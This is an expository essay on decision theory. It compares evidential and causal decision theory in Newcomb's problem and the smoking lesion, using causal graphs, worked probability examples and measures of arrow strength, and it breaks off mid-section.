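# Causal Graphs and Arrow Strength in Newcomb's Problem and the Smoking Lesion

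## Causal graphs, arrow strength and the two problems

Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion are thought experiments in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure what will follow. In each, an earlier state of the agent, a disposition or a gene, influences both her act and, by a separate route, something she cares about. Her act is therefore evidence about that thing, though it does nothing to cause it. Philosophers have disagreed since 1969 over whether she should act on such evidence.

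Part of the disagreement is about how much the strength of a connection matters. A disposition may almost force an act or only slightly incline the agent towards it, and a gene may multiply her risk of cancer or hardly change it. On one view, the strength of the evidence determines what she should do. On a second view, only the direction of causation matters, so she should ignore any correlation that her act does not cause, however strong it is. On a third view, what matters is her way of deciding, rather than the single act, and whether the outcome depends on it. To compare these views, we need exact statements of the two problems and a notation that represents direction and strength separately.

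### The two problems

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, an agent faces a transparent box containing 1,000 dollars (K) and an opaque box containing either 1,000,000 dollars (M) or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A reliable predictor has already predicted her choice. The opaque box contains the million if the predictor expected her to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected her to take both. She knows all of this except what the prediction was.

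The smoking lesion has a more realistic origin. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, connect it with a hypothesis they attribute to Fisher: smoking does not cause lung cancer, and smokers get more of it because a defective gene causes both the habit and the disease. In the thought experiment, this is true by stipulation. The agent would enjoy smoking, and she prefers it to abstaining both if she will get cancer and if she won't. The question is whether she should smoke. The version on LessWrong, a discussion forum, adds that smoking and cancer show no additional correlation among people who all have the lesion, or among people who all lack it. This condition is important below.

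Schmidtz and Wright use the same letters for both problems, so one table covers both. In the Smoking Lesion, M stands for the value of escaping cancer and K for the pleasure of smoking.

| | Box full, or no cancer | Box empty, or cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, or abstain | M | 0 |
| Take both boxes, or smoke | M + K | K |

In each column the lower row is better by K. Two-boxing and smoking therefore *dominate* their alternatives, meaning they do better whichever column is actual. But the act is also a sign of which column is actual. Schmidtz and Wright suppose that the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, whichever act the agent chooses. Then a one-boxer can expect 0.9 × M, or 900,000 dollars, and a two-boxer can expect 0.1 × (M + K) + 0.9 × K, or 101,000 dollars.

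### Nodes, arrows and probability tables

A causal graph is a diagram whose nodes are variables and whose arrows run from direct causes to effects, with no loops. "Direct" has a precise sense here. In the definition that Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, use, an arrow from X to Y means that changing X from outside changes the distribution of Y even while all the other variables in the graph stay constant. The core of each problem is a fork:

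smoking ← gene → cancer

act ← disposition → prediction → contents of the opaque box

Both graphs also have arrows from the act and the outcome to the agent's payoff. The gene and the disposition are *common causes*, meaning earlier variables with causal paths to both the act and the outcome.

In Newcomb's problem, no arrow runs from the act to the prediction, because the prediction comes earlier, and none runs from the prediction to the act, because the agent does not see the prediction. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point out that an arrow straight from decision to prediction can reproduce the problem's probabilities but does not represent a causal relation. To make every arrow causal, they add a node for the agent's predisposition to take one box or two. The smoking lesion in its usual form has no arrow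 from smoking to cancer. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, draws one to allow for the possibility that smoking harms some people, and notes that many formulations leave it out.

The arrows in a causal graph have no numbers attached. Weinberger observes in *The Red Herring of Probability Raising* that the graph by itself does not even specify whether a cause raises or lowers the probability of its effect. That information is in the probability tables, one for each node, which give the probability of each value of the node for every combination of values of its direct causes. An arrow also does not mean that the cause guarantees the effect. On the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation*, smoking can cause cancer even though some smokers never get it and some non-smokers do.

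Write G for having the gene, A for smoking and C for cancer. The fork then needs only five numbers: P(G), P(A | G), P(A | not-G), P(C | G) and P(C | not-G), where the upright bar means "given". P(G) is the *base rate*, the frequency of the common cause in the population before anyone has observed an act. The probability of any full combination is a product, for example

P(G, A, C) = P(G) × P(A | G) × P(C | G).

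The last term contains no A, which reflects screening off. A common cause *screens off* its effects from one another when the correlation between them disappears among cases with the same value of the cause. In Stern's example from *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, sales of sunscreen and ice cream rise and fall together, but not once we hold the weather constant. The general rule is the *causal Markov condition*, under which each variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything that is not its effect. This condition lets us read independences off a graph, but not dependences. Smoking and cancer may correlate because they share a cause, but Stern notes that the condition does not require them to, so the fork is compatible with anything from no correlation to a perfect one.

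Authors need not assume screening off. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, Eells and Sober recall that Eells had earlier defended evidential reasoning by assuming that a common cause forms a "conjunctive fork" (a fork with this screening property) with its effects. They then defend evidential reasoning without that assumption. The assumption holds in the standard smoking lesion because the problem stipulates it.

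### Conditioning and intervening

There are two ways to calculate the probability of cancer "if she smokes". *Conditioning* means learning that she smokes and updating every probability in the graph, with all the arrows in place. The update runs backwards from smoking to the gene, then forwards from the gene to cancer. *Intervention* means setting the act from outside, which removes the arrows into it. In Sjölander's version, where an equation determines each variable from its causes, intervening replaces the equation for the act with a constant. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the resulting probability as P(C | do(A)).

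The problem specifies no probabilities, so suppose for illustration that half the population has the gene, that 90 percent of carriers and 10 percent of non-carriers smoke, and that the risk of cancer is 0.5 with the gene and 0.1 without. Then 90 percent of smokers carry the gene, so P(C | A) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46. Only 10 percent of non-smokers carry it, so P(C | not-A) = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.14. Intervening on the act doesn't change how common the gene is, so P(C | do(A)) and P(C | do(not-A)) both equal 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30. *Evidential dependence* is the difference in the probability of cancer when we condition on each act, here 0.46 − 0.14 = 0.32, and *causal dependence* is the difference when we intervene to set each act, here 0.30 − 0.30 = 0.

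One could estimate the interventional probabilities by randomly assigning acts to agents similar enough to oneself and recording how they fare. MacDermott and colleagues add that, in problems with a predictor, the assignment must come from outside the system so that the predictor could not have foreseen it. If the predictor could foresee the assignment, the prediction would still be correlated with the act, which randomising was meant to prevent.

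Intervention can also be formulated without the do-operator. Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening*, argue that much of the dispute over Newcomb-like problems is misplaced, and that it depends on the difference between conditioning on an event and conditioning on an action to bring the event about. Stern represents the intervention to smoke as an extra node, with an arrow into smoking and no causes inside the graph. Conditioning on that node doesn't change the probability of the gene or the cancer, provided the agent doesn't already know whether she will smoke. This condition is needed because smoking is a common effect of the gene and the intervention, and once we know that an effect has occurred, its causes become informative about one another. Stern gives the example of a diner who falls ill after eating at two restaurants and suspects the dinner when she learns that the lunch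 was clean.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

Two decision theories correspond to the two operations. Let s range over the states the agent cares about (box full or empty, cancer or none), and let v(a, s) be the value of doing act a in state s. Evidential decision theory, or EDT, directs her to choose the act with the highest

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × v(a, s),

while causal decision theory, or CDT, directs her to choose the act with the highest

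U(a) = Σ P(s | do(a)) × v(a, s).

The formulas differ only in the "do".

For Newcomb's problem with the 90 percent predictor, V is 900,000 dollars for one-boxing and 101,000 dollars for two-boxing, as calculated above, so EDT favours one-boxing. For CDT, let p be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. Intervening on her act does not change p, so one-boxing is worth pM and two-boxing is worth pM + K, which is 1,000 dollars more whatever the value of p. CDT favours smoking in the smoking lesion for the same reason. EDT favours abstaining, provided that she dislikes cancer enough compared with the pleasure of smoking and that the correlation still holds given everything else she knows about herself. Stern states this proviso explicitly.

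Not all causal decision theorists define their theory through interventions. The philosopher David Lewis took the states to be complete hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on her acts, and weighted each hypothesis by its unconditional probability. Brian Skyrms had a closely related formula, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that these versions all lead to the same choice in cases such as Newcomb's problem. Hitchcock, in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, extends the proposal to understand CDT in terms of interventions. *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* raises three problems for this proposal and suggests that fixing them leads back to roughly what Lewis and Skyrms had. The choice of formulation makes no difference for the two graphs here.

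Sjölander complains that authors routinely call these probabilities subjective without separating the agent's opinions from the facts about the population she belongs to. In the calculations that follow, the agent's opinions match the population frequencies, and she has no special information about herself.

### Three things called strength

People who describe the connection in these problems as strong or weak may have any of three quantities in mind.

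The strength of the arrow from the common cause to the act is P(A | G) − P(A | not-G), the difference the gene makes to the probability of smoking. In the example, this is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The strength of the arrow from the common cause to the outcome is P(C | G) − P(C | not-G), which is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. These two causal mechanisms together produce a correlation between smoking and cancer, which is measured by the evidential dependence, P(C | A) − P(C | not-A) = 0.32. Of the three quantities, only the evidential dependence can be observed directly by comparing cancer rates among smokers and abstainers.

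In Newcomb's problem the path to the outcome has an intermediate step, the prediction. If a disposition to one-box raises the probability of a one-box prediction by 0.9, and the predictor always fills the box according to the prediction, then the disposition raises the probability of a full box by 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Papers usually give the *predictor accuracy*, R, instead of these arrow strengths. R is the probability that the prediction matches the act, and it is commonly taken to be the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. The probability of a full box is then R for a one-boxer and 1 − R for a two-boxer, so the evidential dependence is 2R − 1, or 0.8 when R = 0.9. A stated accuracy therefore determines the evidential dependence but not the strengths of the arrows that produce it.

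### The product identity

How do the two arrows combine? Start with the probability of cancer given smoking, and split the smokers into those with and without the gene:

P(C | A) = P(G | A) × P(C | G, A) + P(not-G | A) × P(C | not-G, A).

Because the gene screens off smoking from cancer, P(C | G, A) is just P(C | G), and P(C | not-G, A) is just P(C | not-G). Since P(not-G | A) equals 1 − P(G | A), the line becomes

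P(C | A) = P(C | not-G) + P(G | A) × [P(C | G) − P(C | not-G)].

The same steps for abstainers give the same expression with P(G | not-A) in place of P(G | A). Subtract one from the other and the leading term cancels:

P(C | A) − P(C | not-A) = [P(G | A) − P(G | not-A)] × [P(C | G) − P(C | not-G)].

The evidential dependence is the product of the two brackets. The right bracket is the strength of the arrow from gene to cancer. The left bracket compares gene rates among people who do and do not smoke. This differs from the strength of the arrow from gene to smoking, which compares smoking rates among people with and without the gene. Because the left bracket goes from effect to cause, it depends on how common the gene was to begin with.

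The identity holds when the gene is either present or absent and fully screens off the act from cancer. If smoking also affected cancer directly, P(C | G, A) would no longer reduce to P(C | G), and the evidential dependence would not factor this way.

### Why a strong arrow need not give strong evidence

Suppose again that P(A | G) = 0.9 and P(A | not-G) = 0.1, and that half of a group of 1,000 people have the gene. Then 450 of the 500 carriers smoke, as do 50 of the 500 non-carriers. So 90% of smokers carry the gene, compared with 10% of non-smokers, and the left-hand bracket is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.80.

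If only 10 people in a population of 1,000 have the gene, 9 of those 10 smoke, as do 99 of the 990 others. The gene is then carried by 9 of the 108 smokers (8.3 percent) and 1 of the 892 abstainers (about 0.1 percent), so the bracket drops to about 0.08. The gene affects behaviour as strongly as before, but most smokers now smoke for some other reason, so smoking is only weak evidence of having the gene.

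The general relation is

P(G | A) − P(G | not-A) = [P(A | G) − P(A | not-G)] × P(G)P(not-G) / [P(A)P(not-A)].

The fraction compares how evenly the population splits between people with and without the gene to how evenly it splits between people who do and don't perform the act. It is small when the gene is rare and the act is fairly common. It can also be larger than 1, in which case a weak arrow can give strong evidence. Suppose half the population has the gene, only carriers ever smoke, and just one carrier in ten does. The arrow from gene to smoking has a strength of only 0.10, yet every smoker is a carrier, compared with 47 percent of abstainers. The table compares the cases, with the arrow from gene to cancer kept at 0.4 in all of them.

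| Strength of arrow from gene to smoking | Base rate of gene | Gene rate among smokers | Gene rate among abstainers | Difference | Evidential dependence of cancer on smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.083 | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.21 |

The description of the predictor can mislead in a similar way. Schmidtz and Wright credit the philosopher Isaac Levi with noticing that "right 90 percent of the time" most naturally describes the probability of the act given the prediction, and that this does not entail a 0.9 probability of the prediction given the act. Using the same counts as above, suppose the predictor expects 10 players in 1,000 to take one box and is right about 9 of them, and expects the other 990 to take both and is right about 891. The predictor is then right about 900 of the 1,000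 players, but only 9 of the 108 who take one box find the million. The evidential dependence of a full box on one-boxing is therefore about 0.08, not 0.8. This is still enough for EDT to favour one box, because a million is so much larger than a thousand.

### Formal measures of causal strength

Statisticians have several measures of how strongly one variable influences another, and these also differ in whether they depend on the base rate. The simplest is the *average causal effect*, P(Y | do(X)) − P(Y | do(not-X)). Sprenger (2017), in *Foundations of a Probabilistic Theory of Causal Strength*, derives different measures from sets of conditions and argues for one in this family, the difference that interventions on the cause make to the probability of the effect. Neither graph has a confounder between the common cause and its effects, so the average causal effect of the gene on smoking is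 simply the difference in conditional probabilities, 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, at every base rate.

Janzing and colleagues measure what an arrow contributes to the whole distribution. They treat the arrow as a communication channel, cut it, and feed the receiving end an independent random input with the same distribution as the original cause. The arrow's strength is the relative entropy between the old distribution and the new one, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. When the effect has only one cause in the graph, this equals the mutual information between cause and effect, which is the average amount one learns about either from observing the other. The arrow from gene to smoking has a strength of about 0.53 bits when half the population has the gene and about 0.02 bits when one person in a hundred does.

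So the mechanism is equally strong in both populations by one measure, but more than twenty times weaker in the second population by the other. Janzing and colleagues describe mutual information as the *factual* influence of a cause, given how it actually varies. They contrast it with channel capacity, the most information the mechanism could transmit under any distribution of its input, which they regard as its *potential* influence. The capacity of this arrow is 0.53 bits in both populations. Saying that the gene "strongly" influences smoking could refer to either kind of influence, but only factual influence changes with the base rate, as the evidence does.

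## The view that strength of evidence decides

The same pair of arrows can produce strong evidence in one population and weak evidence in another, depending on the base rate. On the evidential view, an agent who moves from one population to the other may therefore have reason to choose differently. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave this view its standard form in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), where he ranks acts and events on a single scale. People who cannot affect the weather can still prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one, in the sense that sun would be better news. Jeffrey's later text *Decision* defines the *desirability* of a proposition as the agent's expected utility given that the proposition is true. An option is a proposition that the agent can make true, so its desirability is the quantity V(a) defined above, which involves no causal notion.

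Arif Ahmed defends the view in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). He argues that an act should be judged by how strongly it indicates an outcome, whether it causes the outcome or is merely a symptom of it. In one of his examples, an act helps to cause an outcome but is almost no evidence for it. On the eve of a battle, a medieval soldier can buy a suit of armour for thirty florins, but a predictor has told him that he will die the next day. Such predictions come true 99 percent of the time, whether or not the soldier wears armour. Armour still stops blows, but buying it gives him almost no evidence that he will survive, so under EDT he should spend the money on getting drunk. Ahmed also thinks EDT is the simpler theory, since an evidentialist can choose without knowing which way the causal arrows run. He therefore asks causalists to show that causal knowledge leads to better choices.

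Terence Horgan reached one-boxing by a different route, through counterfactuals, which are statements about what would happen if things were otherwise. We usually evaluate them by holding the past fixed. According to Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, Horgan argued in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem* (1981) that one-boxing follows if we read them in a "backtracking" way. On this reading we let the past vary with the act, so that if the agent took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and filled the box. This is natural when the predictor is almost never wrong, but much less so when he is right 51 percent of the time, because he is then barely more likely than not to have foreseen her choice. Jeffrey's formula works better with weak evidence because it weights each outcome by its probability.

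### How much evidence Newcomb's problem requires

Write F for the opaque box being full. The two desirabilities are

V(one box) = P(F | one box) × M

V(both boxes) = P(F | both boxes) × M + K.

One-boxing therefore has the higher value when

[P(F | one box) − P(F | both boxes)] × M > K.

One-boxing is more desirable when the bracketed term, the evidential dependence of a full box on one-boxing, exceeds K/M. With a million in one box and a thousand in the other, K/M is 0.001. Jeffrey therefore treats the predictor's near-certainty as a red herring, since any dependence above 0.001 is enough.

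If the predictor is equally accurate about both acts, the bracket is 2R − 1, and the condition (2R − 1) × M > K rearranges to

R > 1/2 + K/(2M).

For the usual amounts, R must exceed 0.5005. Neal (2026) calculates the same threshold in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, though he favours taking both boxes in realistic versions of the problem. He mentions that some authors reduce the ratio of M to K, perhaps because this makes it more plausible that the agent values money in proportion to its amount. When M is only ten times K, R must exceed 0.55. If the transparent box held half a million dollars, R would have to exceed 0.75, and if it held a full million, one-boxing would not be the better choice even with a perfect predictor.

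On the evidential view, any evidential dependence is relevant, however weak, and whether it decides the choice depends on the stakes. Cavalcanti makes a similar but more general point that wherever the causal and conditional probabilities differ, some choice of utilities will make causal and evidential decision theory disagree.

The predictor may also be better at recognising one kind of player than the other. Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) states the condition in a form that covers this case: the agent's probability of a full box given one-boxing must exceed her probability of a full box given two-boxing by more than 0.001. Suppose the predictor recognises 99 percent of two-boxers but only 5 percent of one-boxers. The probability of a full box is then 0.05 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing. The expected payoff is 50,000 dollars for one-boxing and 11,000 dollars for two-boxing,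 so EDT still favours one-boxing.

### Levi's objection

The problem is often introduced by saying that the predictor has nearly always been right. In *Newcomb's many problems*, first published in 1975, Levi (1978) objected that this is not enough information, and the example of the 1,000 players illustrates why. Neal reports that Levi concluded the problem has no determinate solution.

In that example EDT still favoured one box, but the same missing information can also leave its advice undetermined. Suppose 99 percent of players take both boxes, and a predictor with no skill predicts two-boxing every time. He is right about 99 percent of players, but the opaque box is always empty, so the evidential dependence is zero and EDT advises taking both boxes. Another predictor could have the same record by being right about 99 percent of one-boxers and 99 percent of two-boxers, and EDT would then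 advise taking one box. An agent who knows only the track record cannot tell which predictor she faces.

Neal replies that it is natural to stipulate the conditional probabilities directly, with the same R for one-boxers and two-boxers. R then describes the predictor's skill regardless of how many players of each kind there are. This reply works for a thought experiment, where the author can stipulate the probabilities. Levi's point still matters when applying the result to an actual predictor, because that requires separate success rates for one-boxers and two-boxers.

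### The same inequality for smoking

In the smoking lesion, let e be the value of the pleasure of smoking and L the loss from cancer, and set the value of abstaining without cancer at zero. Then

V(smoke) = e − P(C | A) × L

V(abstain) = −P(C | not-A) × L,

and abstaining is better when

[P(C | A) − P(C | not-A)] × L > e.

This is the inequality from Newcomb's problem with L in place of M and e in place of K, so the evidential dependence must exceed e/L.

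In Cavalcanti's version, 20 percent of smokers and 2 percent of non-smokers carry the gene. Almost every carrier develops cancer, and hardly anyone else does, so the cancer risks are also 0.2 and 0.02. The pleasure of smoking has a utility of 1, and cancer has a utility of −100. The dependence of 0.18 is far above the threshold of 0.01, so abstaining is clearly the better choice under EDT. Cavalcanti's expected utilities are −19 for smoking and −2 for abstaining.

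The evidential dependence changes with the base rate, so EDT's advice can change too. Take the two populations from the previous section, in which 90 percent of carriers and 10 percent of non-carriers smoke. Let the risk of cancer be 0.8 with the gene and 0.05 without it, and let the pleasure be worth 1 and the loss be 10. The threshold is then 0.10. In both populations, the arrow from gene to smoking has a strength of 0.80 and the arrow from gene to cancer 0.75.

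| | Half the population has the gene | One person in a hundred has it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of cancer among smokers | 0.725 | 0.113 |
| Risk of cancer among abstainers | 0.125 | 0.051 |
| Evidential dependence | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| Value of smoking | −6.25 | −0.13 |
| Value of abstaining | −1.25 | −0.51 |
| Advice of EDT | Abstain | Smoke |

The advice is opposite even though the arrows are the same. With these numbers, EDT advises abstaining whenever the base rate of the gene is between about 1.7 and 98.3 percent. Outside that range, the agent can already be fairly sure whether she has the gene, so her act adds too little evidence to outweigh the pleasure of smoking.

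Suppose an agent who is about to smoke believes the gene is rare, but then learns that half the people in her town have it and that she is a typical resident. Under EDT, she should now give up smoking, although she has learned nothing new about what smoking does to anyone. A causalist will say that the news gives her a reason to worry about her health but no reason to abstain. An evidentialist will answer that smoking has become a much worse sign, and that choosing well means choosing the act that is the best sign. Some defenders of EDT would avoid the conflict by denying that she can learn anything from the act that she doesn't already know from her own desires.

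In Jeffrey's smoking example, the bad form of the gene has a base rate of 0.3. People with it continue to smoke with probability 0.9 and people without it with probability 0.5, and their cancer risks are 0.2 and 0.01 respectively. The risk is then 0.093 for those who continue and 0.025 for those who quit. The dependence is only about 0.07, but with Jeffrey's payoffs quitting is still better by 1.8 units.

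However, he did not accept the result as advice. Such conditional probabilities shift as the agent learns which way she is inclined, and he came to doubt that Newcomb problems are real decision problems. He also notes that elsewhere he had treated them as real and accepted two-boxing as the right answer. His formula is still the clearest statement of the evidential view, but he did not consistently support one-boxing.

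### The argument from average winnings

The best-known argument for acting on the evidence appeals to results. People who take one box mostly leave with a million dollars, and people who take both mostly leave with a thousand. If two-boxers are so clever, the one-boxers ask, why aren't they rich? Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, defend the argument, and Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out their version in steps:

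1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. One-boxing therefore foreseeably does better.
4. CDT therefore commits anyone facing the problem to the foreseeably worse option.

Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to one-box, since everyone knows that this strategy does better on average.

Causalists accept the first step and reject the conclusion. Lewis replies that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because the million wasn't there when they chose. In his words, "the riches were reserved for the irrational." Schwarz argues in *Why ain'cha rich?*, a blog post on Ahmed's book, that the two groups faced different options. A one-boxer who won a million was choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while a two-boxer who won a thousand was choosing between nothing and $1,000. Each two-boxer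 therefore took the larger sum available to her. Schwarz compares the one-boxers' argument to telling people to fly first class because the passengers there are rich.

Ahmed grants that two-boxing is best given what is in the boxes, but he denies that this is relevant, because people who attend to it consistently end up with less. He and Schwarz disagree about which players count as having faced the same choice. Ahmed groups players by what they know when they choose, and one-boxers then do better. Schwarz groups them by everything outside their control, including the contents of the opaque box, which puts two-boxers ahead by exactly a thousand dollars. He admits that he has no justification for his grouping that an evidentialist would have to accept, and he thinks that Ahmed has none for his own. *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* gives a different argument against the causal reply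 that the poor two-boxers had no opportunity to get rich. In Frankfurt cases, which are familiar from debates about free will, something in the background would have prevented the agent from acting otherwise, though it never has to intervene. The paper argues that anyone who accepts the usual claim that the agent in these cases lacks alternatives cannot also give the causal reply.

Schwarz seems right that the argument gives EDT no independent support. The average winnings of one-boxers are the expected winnings given that the agent takes one box. Saying that this average should guide the choice therefore amounts to saying that the agent should maximise V, which was the point in dispute.

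Lewis reached a similar verdict using the 0.001 threshold. He had hoped to show that a good enough predictor can enrich irrational people, whatever rationality turns out to be. To test this, he imagines a predictor who leaves the million exactly when he predicts that the player will choose irrationally by the evidential standard. If the evidential dependence of a full box on one-boxing is below 0.001, one-boxing is irrational, so the predictor rewards it and the dependence is close to 1. If the dependence is above 0.001, two-boxing is irrational, so the predictor rewards that and the dependence is about −1. If it is exactly 0.001, neither act is irrational, so the predictor never leaves the million and the dependence is zero. All three cases are contradictory, so no such predictor is possible. An evidentialist can therefore consistently deny that irrational people could ever be foreseeably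 enriched, and Lewis calls the result a standoff.

Another way to test the argument is to look for problems in which evidentialists earn less. Schwarz describes one from Frank Arntzenius. The Yankees win 90 percent of their games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins 1 dollar or loses 2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins 2 dollars or loses 1. Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win her bet. If she hears that she will win, betting on the Red Sox brings her 2 dollars rather than 1. If she hears that she will lose, betting on the Red Sox costs her 1 dollar rather than 2. EDT therefore always recommends the Red Sox, at an average loss of 70 cents a game, while CDT recommends the Yankees, at an average gain of 70 cents. Ahmed and Price object that the example is subtly incoherent, and that it averages returns over the wrong population of acts, which raises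 the question of grouping again.

Weatherson's own example involves no announcement about the outcome. A player sees how a fair coin lands and says "Up" or "Down". A demon, who has predicted the player's strategy but has not seen the coin, then guesses how it landed. After heads, Up pays at least 40 and Down pays nothing, so every theory recommends Up. After tails, an evidentialist says "Down" because she expects the demon to have predicted her strategy, which makes Down worth 44 to her and Up only 34. What she says therefore always reveals how the coin landed, so the demon always guesses correctly and she averages 42. A player who follows Dmitri Gallow's version of CDT says "Up" both times, so the demon can only guess at random. A wrong guess after heads pays her 400, and she averages 127.

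If Weatherson replaces the 400 with a positive prize below 60, the evidentialist earns more on average, although neither theory's advice depends on the size of that prize. He concludes that for almost any two theories, each earns more than the other in some problems, so a higher average in one problem is poor evidence for a theory. He doesn't take the example to refute EDT. His conclusion weakens the argument from average winnings even for people who find it persuasive in Newcomb's problem.

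### Whether the argument weakens with the predictor

The average advantage of one-boxing is (2R − 1) × M − K, which shrinks steadily as R falls and reaches zero at R = 0.5005. The last column of the table gives the probability that a randomly chosen one-boxer is richer than a randomly chosen two-boxer. This happens only if the predictor was right about both players, so the probability is R².

| R | Average for one-boxers | Average for two-boxers | Advantage of one-boxing | Chance that the one-boxer is richer |
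|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 990,000 | 11,000 | 979,000 | 98% |
| 0.90 | 900,000 | 101,000 | 799,000 | 81% |
| 0.60 | 600,000 | 401,000 | 199,000 | 36% |
| 0.51 | 510,000 | 491,000 | 19,000 | 26% |
| 0.5005 | 500,500 | 500,500 | 0 | 25% |

The argument about averages is as valid when the predictor is right 51 percent of the time as when it is right 99 percent of the time. Neal makes this point about Ahmed and Price, who suppose a predictor that is right 95 percent of the time but whose reasoning applies equally well at 51 percent. The causal reply doesn't depend on R either, since the contents of the box are settled before the choice in every row.

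The taunt does lose its force. Once R drops below about 0.71, the two-boxer in a random pair is more likely than not to be the richer one, and she could fairly ask the one-boxer the same question. At 51 percent, nearly half of the two-boxers have more than a million dollars. The gap between the averages would also be hard to see, since each group would need about 5,500 players for the expected gap to be twice its standard error. Anyone who found one-boxing compelling because the one-boxers are visibly rich should find it less compelling here, though the evidential calculation still favours it. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60 percent of the time. Neal disagrees and thinks many people would still take one.

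A lower R also makes it easier for an agent to doubt that the average applies to her. Neal points out that if the predictor is right about 90 percent of people, she may suspect that some unusual trait puts her among the other 10 percent. If he is right about 99.99 percent, she would have to believe that she is the one person in ten thousand he gets wrong.

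## The view that direction decides and strength does not

Causal decision theorists think that an agent in Newcomb's problem should take both boxes whether the predictor is right 51 percent or 99.99 percent of the time. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed an early version of the theory in the 1970s, and Lewis and James Joyce later gave their own. Gibbard and Harper weight each outcome by the probability that it would follow if the agent did the act, and they read "would" without the backtracking that Horgan allowed. In Joyce's version, the agent subjunctively supposes that she does the act.

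### The dominance argument

By the time the agent chooses, the opaque box is either full or empty. Two-boxing is better by K in both cases, however accurate the predictor is. Nozick imagined a friend who can see into the opaque box from behind. The friend is not allowed to speak, but the agent knows the friend would want her to take both boxes whatever was inside.

Dominance is not always a good reason for choosing. A student who will either pass or fail an exam might reason that in both cases she is better off having spent the evening at the cinema. That is bad reasoning if revising makes her more likely to pass. The argument needs the further premise that the act has no influence on which case is actual, and this is where the direction of the arrows matters. For a causalist, one-boxing is better when

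[P(F | do(one box)) − P(F | do(both boxes))] × M > K,

which is the evidential inequality with "do" added. The bracket is now the causal dependence of a full box on one-boxing, and it is zero because the act comes after the box has been filled.

The same holds for smoking. Abstaining is better when the causal dependence of cancer on smoking, multiplied by the loss L, exceeds the pleasure e. In the standard smoking lesion the dependence is zero, so the agent should smoke. If smoking did raise the risk of cancer, a causalist's choice would depend on how much. With a pleasure of 1 and a loss of 10, she should smoke if it adds 5 percentage points to the risk and abstain if it adds 15. So the view makes only the strength of arrows leading into the act irrelevant, along with any correlation they produce. The strength of arrows leading out of the act matters to a causalist as much as it does to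 anyone.

### How an intervention removes the arrow

Causal graphs give a mechanical account of why the strength of the arrow into the act drops out. Judea Pearl built the do-operator for such calculations, and Glymour and Meek brought the method to Newcomb-like problems. For the smoking lesion, begin with the probability of a full combination:

P(G, A, C) = P(G) × P(A | G) × P(C | G).

The middle factor contains everything the graph represents about how the gene influences smoking. An intervention that makes the agent smoke deletes this factor and sets A to "smokes". The other two factors stay as they were, because the intervention changes neither how common the gene is nor what it does to the lungs. What remains is P(G) × P(C | G), and adding up the cases with and without the gene gives

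P(C | do(A)) = P(G) × P(C | G) + P(not-G) × P(C | not-G).

The strength of the arrow from gene to smoking was P(A | G) − P(A | not-G), and neither term appears in the result. The base rate and the strength of the arrow from gene to cancer do appear, but the calculation for abstaining gives the same expression, so both cancel when the agent compares the two acts.

Huber's *Intervening is Conditioning* gives a general formula for the probability of an outcome under an intervention on an act. The formula averages the probability of the outcome given the act and each possible state of the act's direct causes, weighting each state by its *prior* probability. Ordinary conditioning averages the same quantities but weights each state by its probability *given the act*. The strength of the arrow into the act affects only the weights used in conditioning.

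The table varies that strength in a population where half the people have the gene and the risk of cancer is 0.5 with the gene and 0.1 without it.

| P(smoke), with and without the gene | Strength of arrow into the act | Cancer risk given smoking | Cancer risk given abstaining | Evidential dependence | Risk under either intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
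| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.4996 | 0.1004 | 0.399 | 0.30 |

In Newcomb's problem, the deleted factor is the probability of the act given the agent's disposition. The probability of a full box is then the prior, p, under either intervention, whatever the value of R.

### A predictor who makes the same prediction for everyone

None of this will persuade someone who thinks that such correlations should count. Neal tries to persuade one-boxers by starting from the smoking lesion, where he expects them to agree with the causalist. He knows of nobody who thinks the agent in that case should abstain. An abstainer might ask a dying smoker why, if she is so smart, she is dying, but the smoker can answer that she has the lesion through no fault of her own. Neal then moves towards Newcomb's problem through an *impersonal* version, in which the predictor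 does not try to distinguish between participants.

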